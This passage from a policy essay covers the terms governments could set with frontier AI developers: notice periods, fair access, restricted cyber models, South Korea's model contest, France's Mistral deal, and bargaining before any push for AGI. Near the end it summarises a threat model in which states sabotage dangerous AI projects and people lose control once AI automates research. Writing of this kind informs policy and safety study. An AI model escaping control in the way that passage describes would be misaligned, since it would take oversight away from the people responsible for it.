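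| Firewall | Copying a product from its maker's data | Breaches are hard to detect |
| Separation of models from applications | The developer's motive to favour itself | Users may lose products that work well together |
| Portability | High costs of moving to another model | Another developer must have a good enough model |

A notice period gives customers the most protection for the least trouble. Windsurf had a few days to replace its lost capacity, while Cursor would have had 76. A 90-day minimum would burden developers little, and an official could check compliance from the dates on two letters. The developer should also have to supply new models during the notice period, because otherwise the customer's product would start to fall behind on the day the notice arrives. The developer could suspend a customer at once for an attack or a serious security breach, but should have to give its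 evidence to the arbitrator within a few days.

A developer could also, with little effort, publish its prices, release dates and reasons for ending a contract, including whether it would stop serving a customer that a competitor buys. If such terms had been published, Windsurf's owners could have considered the risk of losing access before they negotiated with OpenAI.

A non-discrimination rule would do more, but applying it requires more judgement. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting Windsurf's access. That depends on whether a company OpenAI was about to buy counts as similar to companies it was not buying. An arbitrator might reasonably accept a fear that the customer's new owner would use the model's answers for training. Banning that use and auditing compliance would address the concern without cutting off access, and OpenAI's December agreement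 with SpaceX seems to take roughly this approach.

A firewall between a developer's application staff and its customers' data would be harder to run than United Launch Alliance's, because engineers who look for misuse or faults need to see some customer requests. The developer could let them read requests for those purposes and log who reads them, so that an auditor could check whether anyone on the coding-tool team had opened a competitor's data.

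Separation is the strictest option. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, two American law professors, have argued since 2024 for applying the tools of utility law to AI, including separation and non-discrimination. Narechania had earlier suggested that parts of the AI industry may be natural monopolies, markets that a single supplier can serve most cheaply. If that proves true, customers cannot escape bad treatment by switching suppliers, and separation becomes easier to justify. At present several developers compete, and their applications help pay for new models, so a government should try milder duties first.

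Portability makes it easier for a downstream firm to switch developers. The firm can take its prompts and test results with it, but it usually cannot take a customised version of a closed model, because the developer keeps the parameters. A duty on developers could at least let the firm export the data it used to customise the model. The EU's Data Act already obliges cloud companies to help customers switch and bans switching charges from January 2027, but it is unclear how far this applies to AI models. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, Jack Corrigan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has called the leading models a "chokepoint" for applications. They also cite his work for the point that open-weight models give downstream firms a free alternative.

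### The case against these duties

One objection is that developers will invest less if they must share the benefits with competitors. A company that spends billions on a model expects to earn some of that back from applications only it can offer. This is a serious argument against separation and against any duty to supply the model cheaply, but a weak one against notice or published terms, which leave the developer free to charge what it likes. Non-discrimination falls in between, because it doesn't cap the model's price but limits how far the developer can undercut its own customers.

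Critics also fear that officials will end up setting prices. Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers sell different levels of service at different prices, so someone would have to decide whether a discount for a large customer was reasonable. AI prices and products change too quickly for most regulators to hold a hearing on each change. An imputation rule reduces the problem because the official only compares two prices and does not decide what either should be. But allocating the cost of a subscription or a shared computer still involves choices that a company can dispute for months.

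The strongest practical objection is that developers already compete for these customers. OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later. When Windsurf lost access to Claude, it could promote Gemini instead, and it later offered more than 20 models. Models other than OpenAI's handled 95% of Cursor's traffic. A developer that gains a reputation for cutting off customers will probably lose some to its competitors.

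Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market may have a series of temporary monopolies, in which each developer leads for a few months and can harm its customers during that time. The Windsurf case gives this some support, because some users wanted Claude enough to leave Windsurf for competing tools even though other models were available. A start-up may not survive long enough for the next developer to take the lead. But the Cursor episode ended with wider access without any regulator ordering it, and two disputes are weak evidence of a general problem.

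The objections therefore justify different duties for different developers. Governments can ask any developer that receives substantial support to give notice, publish its terms and maintain firewalls, because these duties impose little burden. An imputation rule makes sense only where customers have few alternatives, or where the support itself lets the developer undercut its customers. Officials could review the rule every year and drop it once comparable models are widely available.

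### When a developer should refuse to sell

Some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the model that took over the British institute's simulated network, only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI at first offered its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to "critical cyber defenders", according to AI News Hub (2026), a news aggregator. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives security partners tools that it does not offer to everyone.

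Requiring the developer to serve anyone who can pay, as an innkeeper must, would be reckless here, but letting it refuse anyone it likes lets it decide which security companies succeed. Suppose two equally trustworthy companies check hospital software for weaknesses. One gets a restricted model and finds 40 flaws in a week, while the other finds five with a public model. Hospitals will move to the first company, even though the developer may have given it access only because it already spent more on the developer's products.

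The two duties can work together if the developer has to serve everyone who meets published security conditions and refuse everyone else. The developer should consider what an applicant protects, whether it can repair the flaws it finds, and whether it can keep the model secure. Organisations that maintain widely used software would often come first, because one repair can protect millions of people. The developer should not consider whether an applicant competes with it, buys its other products or has sold it shares. If the developer lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone who qualifies, it could rank applicants by how many people they protect.

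These conditions would tend to exclude small organisations. A rural hospital may have much to protect but nobody who can run an advanced model safely. A developer could reserve some places for security companies or public agencies that agree to work for such organisations at a fixed price.

The developer's own products should get the same treatment. NeuronFeed, another aggregator, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber alongside an updated security plugin for Codex. A developer that used a restricted model in its own commercial security product while denying it to qualified competitors would gain from a restriction it had justified on safety grounds. It should have to offer those competitors the model on the same day and on comparable terms.

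Under the June 2026 order, the government helps developers choose the trusted partners who get a covered model early. Officials can check applicants against intelligence that no company has, which is a good reason to involve them. But they may also favour companies they like, so a refused applicant should get written reasons and a quick appeal to someone who works for neither the developer nor the agency. The developer could publish its conditions for early access without revealing how it checks identities, which would help an impostor.

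Safety and commercial reasons can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI cited its responsibility for Astra when it gave notice to Cursor, but three months later it supplied Astra to Cursor's owner under stronger protections. It may have needed that time to design the protections, or it may have wanted a better deal. If a developer had to state which protection was missing when it refused a customer, the customer could try to provide it and an arbitrator could check the stated reason.

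Restricted access also needs an end date. Once attackers can download a comparable open-weight model, withholding the closed model does little to protect the public, and the selected companies keep an advantage over competitors who could use it for the same defensive work.

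## State-backed model developers in South Korea and France

Businesses in South Korea and France also build on American models, but their governments have no American land, power or credit to bargain with. Both governments have supported domestic developers instead. South Korea runs a contest that gives teams chips and data and eliminates the weakest. The French armed forces ministry negotiated an agreement with one company, Mistral AI.

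### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its foundation model programme in June 2025. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that businesses can adapt to many uses. The programme aimed for models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading recent models. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams from 15 candidates, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*. Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research each led a team. ETRI, a government research institute, joined NC AI's team.

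The ministry gives the teams training data and access to Nvidia B200 chips. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses ‘Fairness’ of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the allocation rose from about 500 chips in late 2025 to 768 in early 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half of the year. The latest increase brought support to 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team. The ministry's 2027 budget plan also included 25 billion won to train specialists in generative AI.

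Evaluations about every six months determine which developers stay. The third is due to end in February 2027 with two finalists, who will receive support until the end of that year.

### What counts as built from scratch?

The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round, but in January 2026 it dropped two. NC AI had performed poorly. Naver Cloud had scored well, but its model used weights trained by the Chinese company Alibaba for its vision encoder, the component that turns images into data the model can process. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, called retraining from scratch "the minimum condition for independence". Under this condition, a team may copy a published design but must train the weights itself.

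Naver Cloud replied that it had built the model's architecture itself and could replace the encoder at any time. AI researchers said developers everywhere reuse such parts, and some observers doubted that officials would have objected to an American encoder.

The rule makes most sense as a test of skill. Engineers who have trained every part of a model can do so again if foreign developers stop publishing theirs. The rule does less to protect supply, because Alibaba cannot take back a copy that Naver already has. A licence may limit how Naver uses that copy, but if this was officials' main worry, they could have given Naver six months to replace the encoder and kept a strong team in the contest.

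### Why Motif lost

The ministry filled the gap with Motif Technologies, a start-up with a very small research team. Its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The ministry still dropped Motif in August. After Motif complained and the other teams agreed, the ministry published the marks, which Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

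| Category (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean government benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

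Ryu told reporters that no single item had been decisive, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026). But the marks from the 49 start-up heads appear to have been decisive. On the benchmarks and expert marks alone, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points and LG AI Research last with 50.1. The start-up heads gave LG 2.9 points more than Motif, which reversed their order.

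Motif argued that reviewers might favour famous companies if they knew who had made each model. Hiding the names would have been an easy way to prevent this. The ministry answered that it had agreed the criteria with all four teams beforehand and that none had objected. Artificial Analysis also found no evidence that any team had trained its model to do well on the test. In October, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams in the contest.

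User ratings belong in a contest meant to produce models that businesses will adopt. But ratings from a panel of 49 people are a narrow basis for ending a company's public support, especially when the ministry changes the criteria every round.

### Open weights as the public's return

If a government pays for a model, it can ask the developer to publish the weights so that others can build on it. LG has published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0, the model it entered in the second round.

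A start-up that downloads the model also needs hardware to run it. At one byte each, the model's 750 billion or so parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, several times the memory of one top-end chip. 이 (2026) reports in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG offered free API access to the model's successor, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November 2026, after developers complained about the equipment that large models need. API access is easier to use but may not last, since LG's earlier free offer, in January, was temporary.

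A government that wants openness in return for its money should therefore ask for both published weights, as a permanent safeguard, and hosted access, for businesses without chips. The agreement would need to specify the licence, the release date and whether the duty covers later models, and to include an exception for dangerous models. South Korea's contest encourages openness less directly, by giving 15 of the 35 expert marks for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute.

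South Korean companies have begun to use the models. The Korea Times reports that SK Telecom has deployed its model commercially on a large scale and that the internet portal Daum has integrated Upstage's. The government is also creating demand. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) describes a planned 250 billion won service, "AI for All", which will offer everyone chatbots and agents built on domestic models. Officials expect 10 million users a day. Because the state pays for the service, heavy use would not show that businesses prefer the domestic models to foreign ones.

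The armed forces are not known to use any of the contest's models, but the government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes defence among its 12 areas.

### The cost of trailing the frontier

By autumn 2026, officials had concluded that 1,000 chips per team would not close the gap with the leading developers. They planned a separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), more than 100 times the latest support for one team. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and the rest would pay for training data. The government would invest the money as equity, and companies would have to match its investment. According to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the ministry hoped to invite applications in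 December and choose recipients as early as February.

The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It approved the new fund that was to pay for the frontier programme but cut the fund's spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). It is not clear how much of that cut, if any, falls on the programme.

Even if private investors matched the full sum, South Korea would have about $7 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing and infrastructure in twelve months. Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the American companies. He hopes instead to come close to China's best open models, as 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*.

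Anyone can already download those Chinese models, so South Korea would be paying mainly for experienced engineers, a model whose training it can inspect, and a supply of models that would continue if Chinese developers stopped publishing. That may be worth $7 billion as insurance. But a South Korean agency that needs early warning, like the British institute, would still have to go to an American developer.

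South Korean businesses may make the same choice. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model to the contest's models if the new programme produces one. He wondered whether the contest was still needed (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

### France's agreement with Mistral

In December 2025 France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral, a company founded in 2023, a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders. The agreement runs for three years at an undisclosed price, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*. All the armed forces, the ministry's departments and the public bodies under it, including the atomic energy commission, can use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD,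 oversees the agreement.

The expected uses include speech transcription, translation and document analysis. Mistral will also adapt its models to military data. In separate work with AMIAD, it is researching robotics and embedded systems, which run inside equipment such as vehicles, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026).

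Mistral's main known duty is to deploy its models on "France's own infrastructure", as it said it would in a statement quoted in CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, so that France keeps control of its data. If the ministry holds its own copy of a model, Mistral cannot easily switch it off during a dispute, but the ministry would still need Mistral for the next model.

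Mistral's publicly disclosed duties serve the ministry. The company is not known to have promised to publish the models it adapts for the armed forces, or to treat other French software companies fairly. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a model trained on military data may reveal some of that data. The ministry could still ask Mistral to publish general improvements it makes with public money.

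The ministry has also kept an alternative. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* describes GenIAl, an assistant that the ministry runs on its own computers, using open-weight models that staff regularly replace. It had more than 100,000 users by the end of 2025. According to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026), France's arms procurement agency began reviewing its contracts in November 2026 so that weapons makers would have to accommodate AI from start-ups and AMIAD. With such clauses, the ministry could replace a supplier's model without buying a new weapon.

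### Competition or negotiation?

South Korea can set terms repeatedly because each team must satisfy the ministry again within months or lose its chips. Outsiders can also check the decisions against the published scores. But the contest spreads chips across several teams while foreign developers concentrate theirs, and companies cannot plan far ahead when the criteria keep changing. The ministry's leverage will also shrink once it has chosen two finalists and promised them support for 2027.

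France avoided those delays and could fit the agreement to military needs. However, a ministry negotiating with one company has no rival bids to compare its terms with, and the public cannot judge the price. France could combine the two methods by negotiating the secret work and inviting bids every year for ordinary services such as translation.

South Korea's frontier programme may move the country closer to the French approach. A few companies would receive far more money, and the government would own shares in the result. As with Intel, officials would have to write any duty to treat customers fairly into the investment agreement.

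### Who needs whom?

Mistral depends on its home market more than a frontier developer does. In July 2025 its chatbot had less than 4% of the French market, according to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for joint public investment. Large public customers therefore matter to it. In May 2026 the state-owned investor Caisse des Dépôts announced a joint purchase for 19 subsidiaries, starting with 40,000 licences (Torregano, 2026, *CDC Partners with Mistral AI*). A government that buys on this scale can ask for published prices or a long notice period, and Mistral has good reason to agree.

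South Korea's teams differ more in size. Support worth 40 billion won is important to a start-up like Upstage but small for SK Telecom, which earns trillions of won a year. SK Telecom may care more about being chosen as a national developer, which could help it win other business.

Smaller countries therefore have the most power over developers that trail the frontier. They have much less over Anthropic or OpenAI, which could manage without their business and whose models these countries need for early warning. A government would do better to ask those companies for things they can easily provide, such as early notice of dangerous capabilities, and to keep a domestic model ready for work that can wait.

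### Pooling support

Tan and colleagues want countries such as South Korea, France, Canada and Japan to form a joint "Public AI Company", modelled on Airbus. In the late 1960s, European governments saw that their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing, so they financed a joint company and committed in advance to buy its aircraft. In the AI version, each country would contribute a company or public laboratory. The partners would share chips, do the initial training of models together, and offer the models through a single API. Each country would then adapt the models to its own language and run them in its own data centres.

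They argue that a country spending $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre cannot compete with the leading developers, and that national champions have little reason to cooperate unless governments bring them together. The South Korean figures support the point about scale. If four countries each invested $3.5 billion and private investors matched the total, they would have $28 billion, or 40% of Anthropic's commitments for one year. That might be enough to stay close to the frontier, though not to lead.

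Pooling would also give governments more bargaining power as customers. A developer might ignore one country's request for fair access, but would find it harder to ignore ten countries that buy together on the same terms. France and Germany said in late 2025 that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP for public administration. They could use it to test joint buying without waiting for a joint developer.

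The Airbus comparison is weakest on how partners would divide the work. Britain can build wings and send them to France for assembly, but a large training run is hard to split between countries. The country that hosted the run would control the most important step, and its partners might depend on it as they now depend on the United States. They could reduce this risk by each keeping a full copy of the model's weights and enough trained staff to continue the work.

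Partners would also have to agree on what independence means. South Korea rejected Naver's model over one Chinese component, so it might not easily accept a model trained mainly in France. Partners could also disagree about military use, since France wants models adapted to its armed forces and another member might forbid that. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the governance problem and suggest starting with four laboratories and building demand for existing open models before training an expensive new one. This would let governments test whether they can agree on terms before they commit billions.

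## Setting terms before a government decides to pursue AGI

South Korea wants its developers to come closer to the frontier. A government could also try to advance the frontier by funding or building artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Hoover essay by Zelikow and colleagues separates the decision to pursue AGI from defensive work, calling defensive work the "base camp" and AGI the "summit".

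At base camp, governments use the companies' best models to learn what enemies could do with AI and to prepare countermeasures. Governments don't have to decide who should build AGI, or how fast, to do this work. In 2024, Zelikow and colleagues thought it was too soon to judge whether governments should own, guide or sponsor the effort to build AGI. They thought defence might require a push for AGI, or governments might only need to keep up with somebody else's. They wanted officials to start working out terms with the companies without waiting for that decision.

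A government has good reason to set terms with frontier AI companies before it decides to pursue AGI. It would need the same few companies for defence work and for developing AGI. Once it has committed itself to AGI, it can hardly do without them, so they can refuse conditions they might have accepted earlier.

### What a government push could look like

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members of the commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, voted for the report. It recommends giving the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommends that the defense secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority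 levels under the Defense Production Act. A chip maker would have to fill a DX order before anyone else's.

The commission attached no duties to this help, and customers could easily suffer from it. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% to train its own models, and the programme takes half of all the chips. If the developer keeps using 40% for training, its customers are left with 10%, a sixth of what they had. Officials could negotiate a minimum supply for existing customers much more easily before they declare AGI the country's first priority.

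*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against such a programme. Schmidt also co-wrote the Hoover essay. The paper imagines a compound in the American desert that China could watch by satellite. The AI built there would endanger China if the United States lost control of it, and might let the United States dominate China otherwise. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, perhaps by bribing insiders or corrupting the training, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. Building underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. The paper calls the standoff between the two countries Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

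Hendrycks and colleagues also think people would probably lose control if AI systems took over AI research completely and made a decade of progress in a year. They fear that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

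The desert compound is Hendrycks and colleagues' own image, and the measures the commission listed would also suit contracts with several companies at their existing sites. The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on who owns a project either, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to attack any AI project that seems dangerous enough. That would include a private laboratory close to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). But a publicly declared race would probably alarm China sooner. A company invited to join one would want protection in return, and the government could ask it to build far from cities and accept inspections, both of which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Remote sites would keep cities away from any attack, and inspections would help a rival tell an ordinary data centre from a threatening one.

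### One project or several

A government could also merge the developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, though with great uncertainty.

Pooling the companies' computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause when the work became dangerous. But China might centralise its own effort in response, and bureaucracy could slow the American one. A government that had justified the merger as a way to win a race would also find it politically hard to stop. The effect on security is also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to guard but spies would try harder to break into them.

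Forethought worries most that a merged project would concentrate power. Competing developers have the skill to expose each other's misconduct, and they sell their best models partly because their rivals do. A merged project would have no such rivals. The government could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access, but Forethought points out that a later government could reverse this policy more easily than remove real competitors.

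There is a strong reason to settle terms for downstream firms before any merger. Today a software company that dislikes one developer's terms can usually try another developer. After a merger, its only protection would be its contract, and the government enforcing that contract would also be running the supplier.

Several countries could instead build AGI together, though Hendrycks and colleagues say this idea has attracted less interest from policymakers. The partners would have to agree terms with each other as well as with the companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the advantages and drawbacks of such a project.

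### A bargaining example

Suppose an agreement would be worth a combined 100 to a government and a developer. Without it, the developer could earn 40 from other customers, and the government could get 30 from other suppliers and its own laboratories. The agreement is therefore worth 30 more than these two fallbacks combined. If the two sides split that gain equally, each adds 15 to its fallback, so the government gets 45 and the developer gets 55.

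Now suppose the government waits, builds its defensive work around this developer, and finds that nobody else can do the work in time. Its fallback is now 0, so the gain from agreeing rises to 60. Each side gets half of that gain on top of its fallback, which leaves the government with 30 and the developer with 70. The agreement is worth as much as before, but the government has lost a third of its share because it no longer has an alternative.

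| Situation | Value of the deal | Developer's fallback | Government's fallback | Government gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two agree early | 100 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| The government comes to depend on the developer | 100 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Each comes to depend on the other | 100 | 10 | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| The government depends on the developer, but the deal has grown | 130 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 85 |
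| The developer grows rich and the government keeps its alternatives | 100 | 60 | 30 | 35 | 65 |

The example assumes that both sides know all these figures, bargain equally well, keep to what they sign and can divide the benefit however they like. The government could take its share as money or in another form, such as a right to test models or fair treatment for the developer's customers.

Waiting does not always hurt the government. It still gets 45 if the developer has come to need public help just as badly, or if the deal has become valuable enough to make up for its weaker position. A government that expected private investment in AI to collapse might sensibly wait.

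Events between 2025 and 2026 look more like the last row. Anthropic's revenue grew until its Pentagon contract was negligible by comparison, so officials lost bargaining power even for work that its competitors could do.

By the same arithmetic, a government can benefit from an alternative it may never use. If a public laboratory or a good open-weight model raised the government's fallback from 30 to 40, the government's share would rise from 45 to 50. It would gain those 5 points in every negotiation, so an alternative can be worth paying for even if it is worse than the developer's model.

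### Four objections to early terms

Terms written before AGI exists may not suit the technology once it arrives. A 1956 decree confined AT&T to regulated communications, but computers later blurred that limit. Officials can reduce this problem by agreeing on procedures instead of technical rules. For example, they could require notice of new models, appoint an arbitrator, and reopen the agreement when AI systems do a stated share of a developer's research without human direction.

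A trigger like that works only if the government knows when a developer has reached it. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information on automated research stays inside the companies. The proposed FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Without such a law, officials would need to put the reporting duty in the agreement.

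Later governments can also abandon the terms, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's rules for data centres on federal land after six months. This makes early terms less valuable but not worthless. In the bargaining example, suppose the terms have a 40% chance of collapsing, which would force the government to negotiate again once it depends on the developer. It can still expect 39 on average, more than the 30 it would get by waiting until then to negotiate. The calculation leaves out the cost of negotiating and any support the government has already handed over.

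Companies face political risk too. Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to investigate how AI companies behaved during Trump's first two years back in office. A developer that fears harsher rules later has a reason to accept moderate ones now, especially if the agreement would be hard for either side to drop.

The objection that early support may itself start the push for AGI is harder to answer. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to develop dangerous capabilities in order to study them, but a data centre built for that purpose can also train a more powerful model. Rival states may not believe that the data centre is only for defence, and a government that has paid for it will be tempted to use it to train such a model.

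Officials can limit this risk by choosing what they pay for. Fist and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, contract directly with developers to monitor their models better and give their safety researchers more computing power. Such support speeds up the race less than a new training site would. For larger projects, an agreement could forbid the developer from training a more capable model on publicly supported chips without a separate public decision. The developer could still move its own chips from defensive work to training, however.

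Finally, a developer with good prospects may refuse. In the bargaining example, it gets 55 by agreeing early and 70 if it waits and becomes the only possible supplier. If another company wins that position, it gets only its fallback of 40. It should wait only if it thinks its chance of becoming the sole supplier is better than even. When four or five companies are close together, most of them cannot reasonably believe that, so a government should make its offer to all of them before one pulls ahead.

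### Atomic energy, where the state came first

American atomic energy developed in the opposite order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that made it. Companies such as General Electric ran some of these plants as contractors but could not own a power reactor. No one could hold a patent on an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons.

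In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build and own nuclear reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. In return, companies had to accept compulsory patent licensing. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare an important invention to be "affected with the public interest", and other licensed companies could then use it for a reasonable royalty. At first, the duty covered only patents that inventors applied for within about five years. President Eisenhower had asked for compulsory licensing because a few contractors already had access to the government's programme and might otherwise build a patent monopoly. Zelikow and colleagues have the same worry about AI companies that receive special support.

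Another safeguard worked less well. The 1954 Act required the attorney general to advise on whether a commercial reactor licence would harm competition. But the commission licensed the early power plants as research projects, so this review did not apply to them until Congress changed the law in 1970. If early terms for AI include a duty that begins with a model's commercial release, a developer could likewise avoid it by continuing to call the model "experimental".

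Even with licences on offer, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 protected them on condition that they bought insurance. The owner of a large reactor had to buy $60 million of private cover, the most that insurers would provide. The government would pay up to $500 million more, and the Act capped total claims from an accident at $560 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, so victims might have recovered only 8% of their losses.

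In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with a pool that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident anywhere in the country. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry body that inspects its members' plants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson lists that body among the American models for regulating AI.

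Congress could offer AI developers a similar exchange by limiting the liability of those that buy insurance, pass outside evaluations and contribute to a common fund. This would make most sense for defensive work, in which a developer may have to train a dangerous model at the government's request. The case is weaker for ordinary products. Reactor makers would not build without protection, but AI developers already sell to millions of customers without it, so a liability cap would mostly shift the cost of accidents from the companies to the people they harm.

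The main difference is bargaining power. In 1954 a company could not lawfully build reactors without the government. In the example, the government would get 65 if the developer's fallback were 0 and its own were 30. Frontier developers, by contrast, have built their models with private money and could carry on without public support. Zelikow and colleagues also warned in 2024 against relying on atomic analogies, partly because companies control this technology and governments had not yet worked out how to deal with them.

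### Has the moment passed?

Companies are pursuing AGI without waiting for governments, although Zelikow and colleagues wrote as if governments would decide whether to push for it. Hendrycks and colleagues observed in 2025 that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" were already under way. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027.

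Governments have meanwhile helped the companies' push for AGI without openly choosing to pursue it. The United States offers land, credit and faster permits for large data centres, with few of the conditions that Biden attached. In September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as the start of a new era. The change of name does not commit the government to building such a system, and Congress is not known to have funded the kind of AGI programme the commission proposed. Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared it with the Manhattan Project, but the mission is meant to speed up scientific research.

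A public AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would no longer be much larger than a private one. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of American GDP. That share would now be about $125 billion, less than twice what Anthropic has to spend on computing and infrastructure within twelve months.

In an open letter in 2026, employees of AI companies called on governments to "pace" frontier development rather than push it forward. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar case that year in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also called for coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

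Fist and colleagues explain how pacing might work. Officials would first define the level of automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed that level, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing from the most dangerous research to other work, such as safety or spreading existing AI more widely. Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but they think pacing will be impossible unless governments prepare now. An agreement with China, for example, would need a way to check what each side is using its chips for, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on that problem.

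These requests improve the government's bargaining position because the companies want something that private investors cannot provide. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, and competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Only a government can require all of them to slow down or give their agreement legal protection.

Pacing could also benefit businesses that build on AI models. If a developer moved a tenth of its chips from research to serving customers, these businesses would get more capacity, perhaps at lower prices. But slower progress at the frontier might also make it harder for competitors to overtake today's leaders. A government that helps the leaders slow down should therefore ask for something in return, such as published terms for outside customers and a route for new developers to join on equal terms.

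Trump has refused the offer. He does not share the fear that AI could escape control, and says its development cannot be held back, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Ferguson recounts that when Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews in May, he told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

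The best time to bargain over today's models has probably passed, at least for the United States, because the leading developers now have more money than any likely contract could offer them. The government can still set terms for a deliberate push towards AGI. Jay Clayton's task force is still at work, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers and public interest groups as well as the companies. The task force could recommend that no public money or priority orders go to an AGI project until the companies involved have agreed how they will supply their existing customers, who may inspect the work and who can order it to stop. Congress could write the same conditions into any law that funded the project, and its power to insist on them would be greatest before the first payment.
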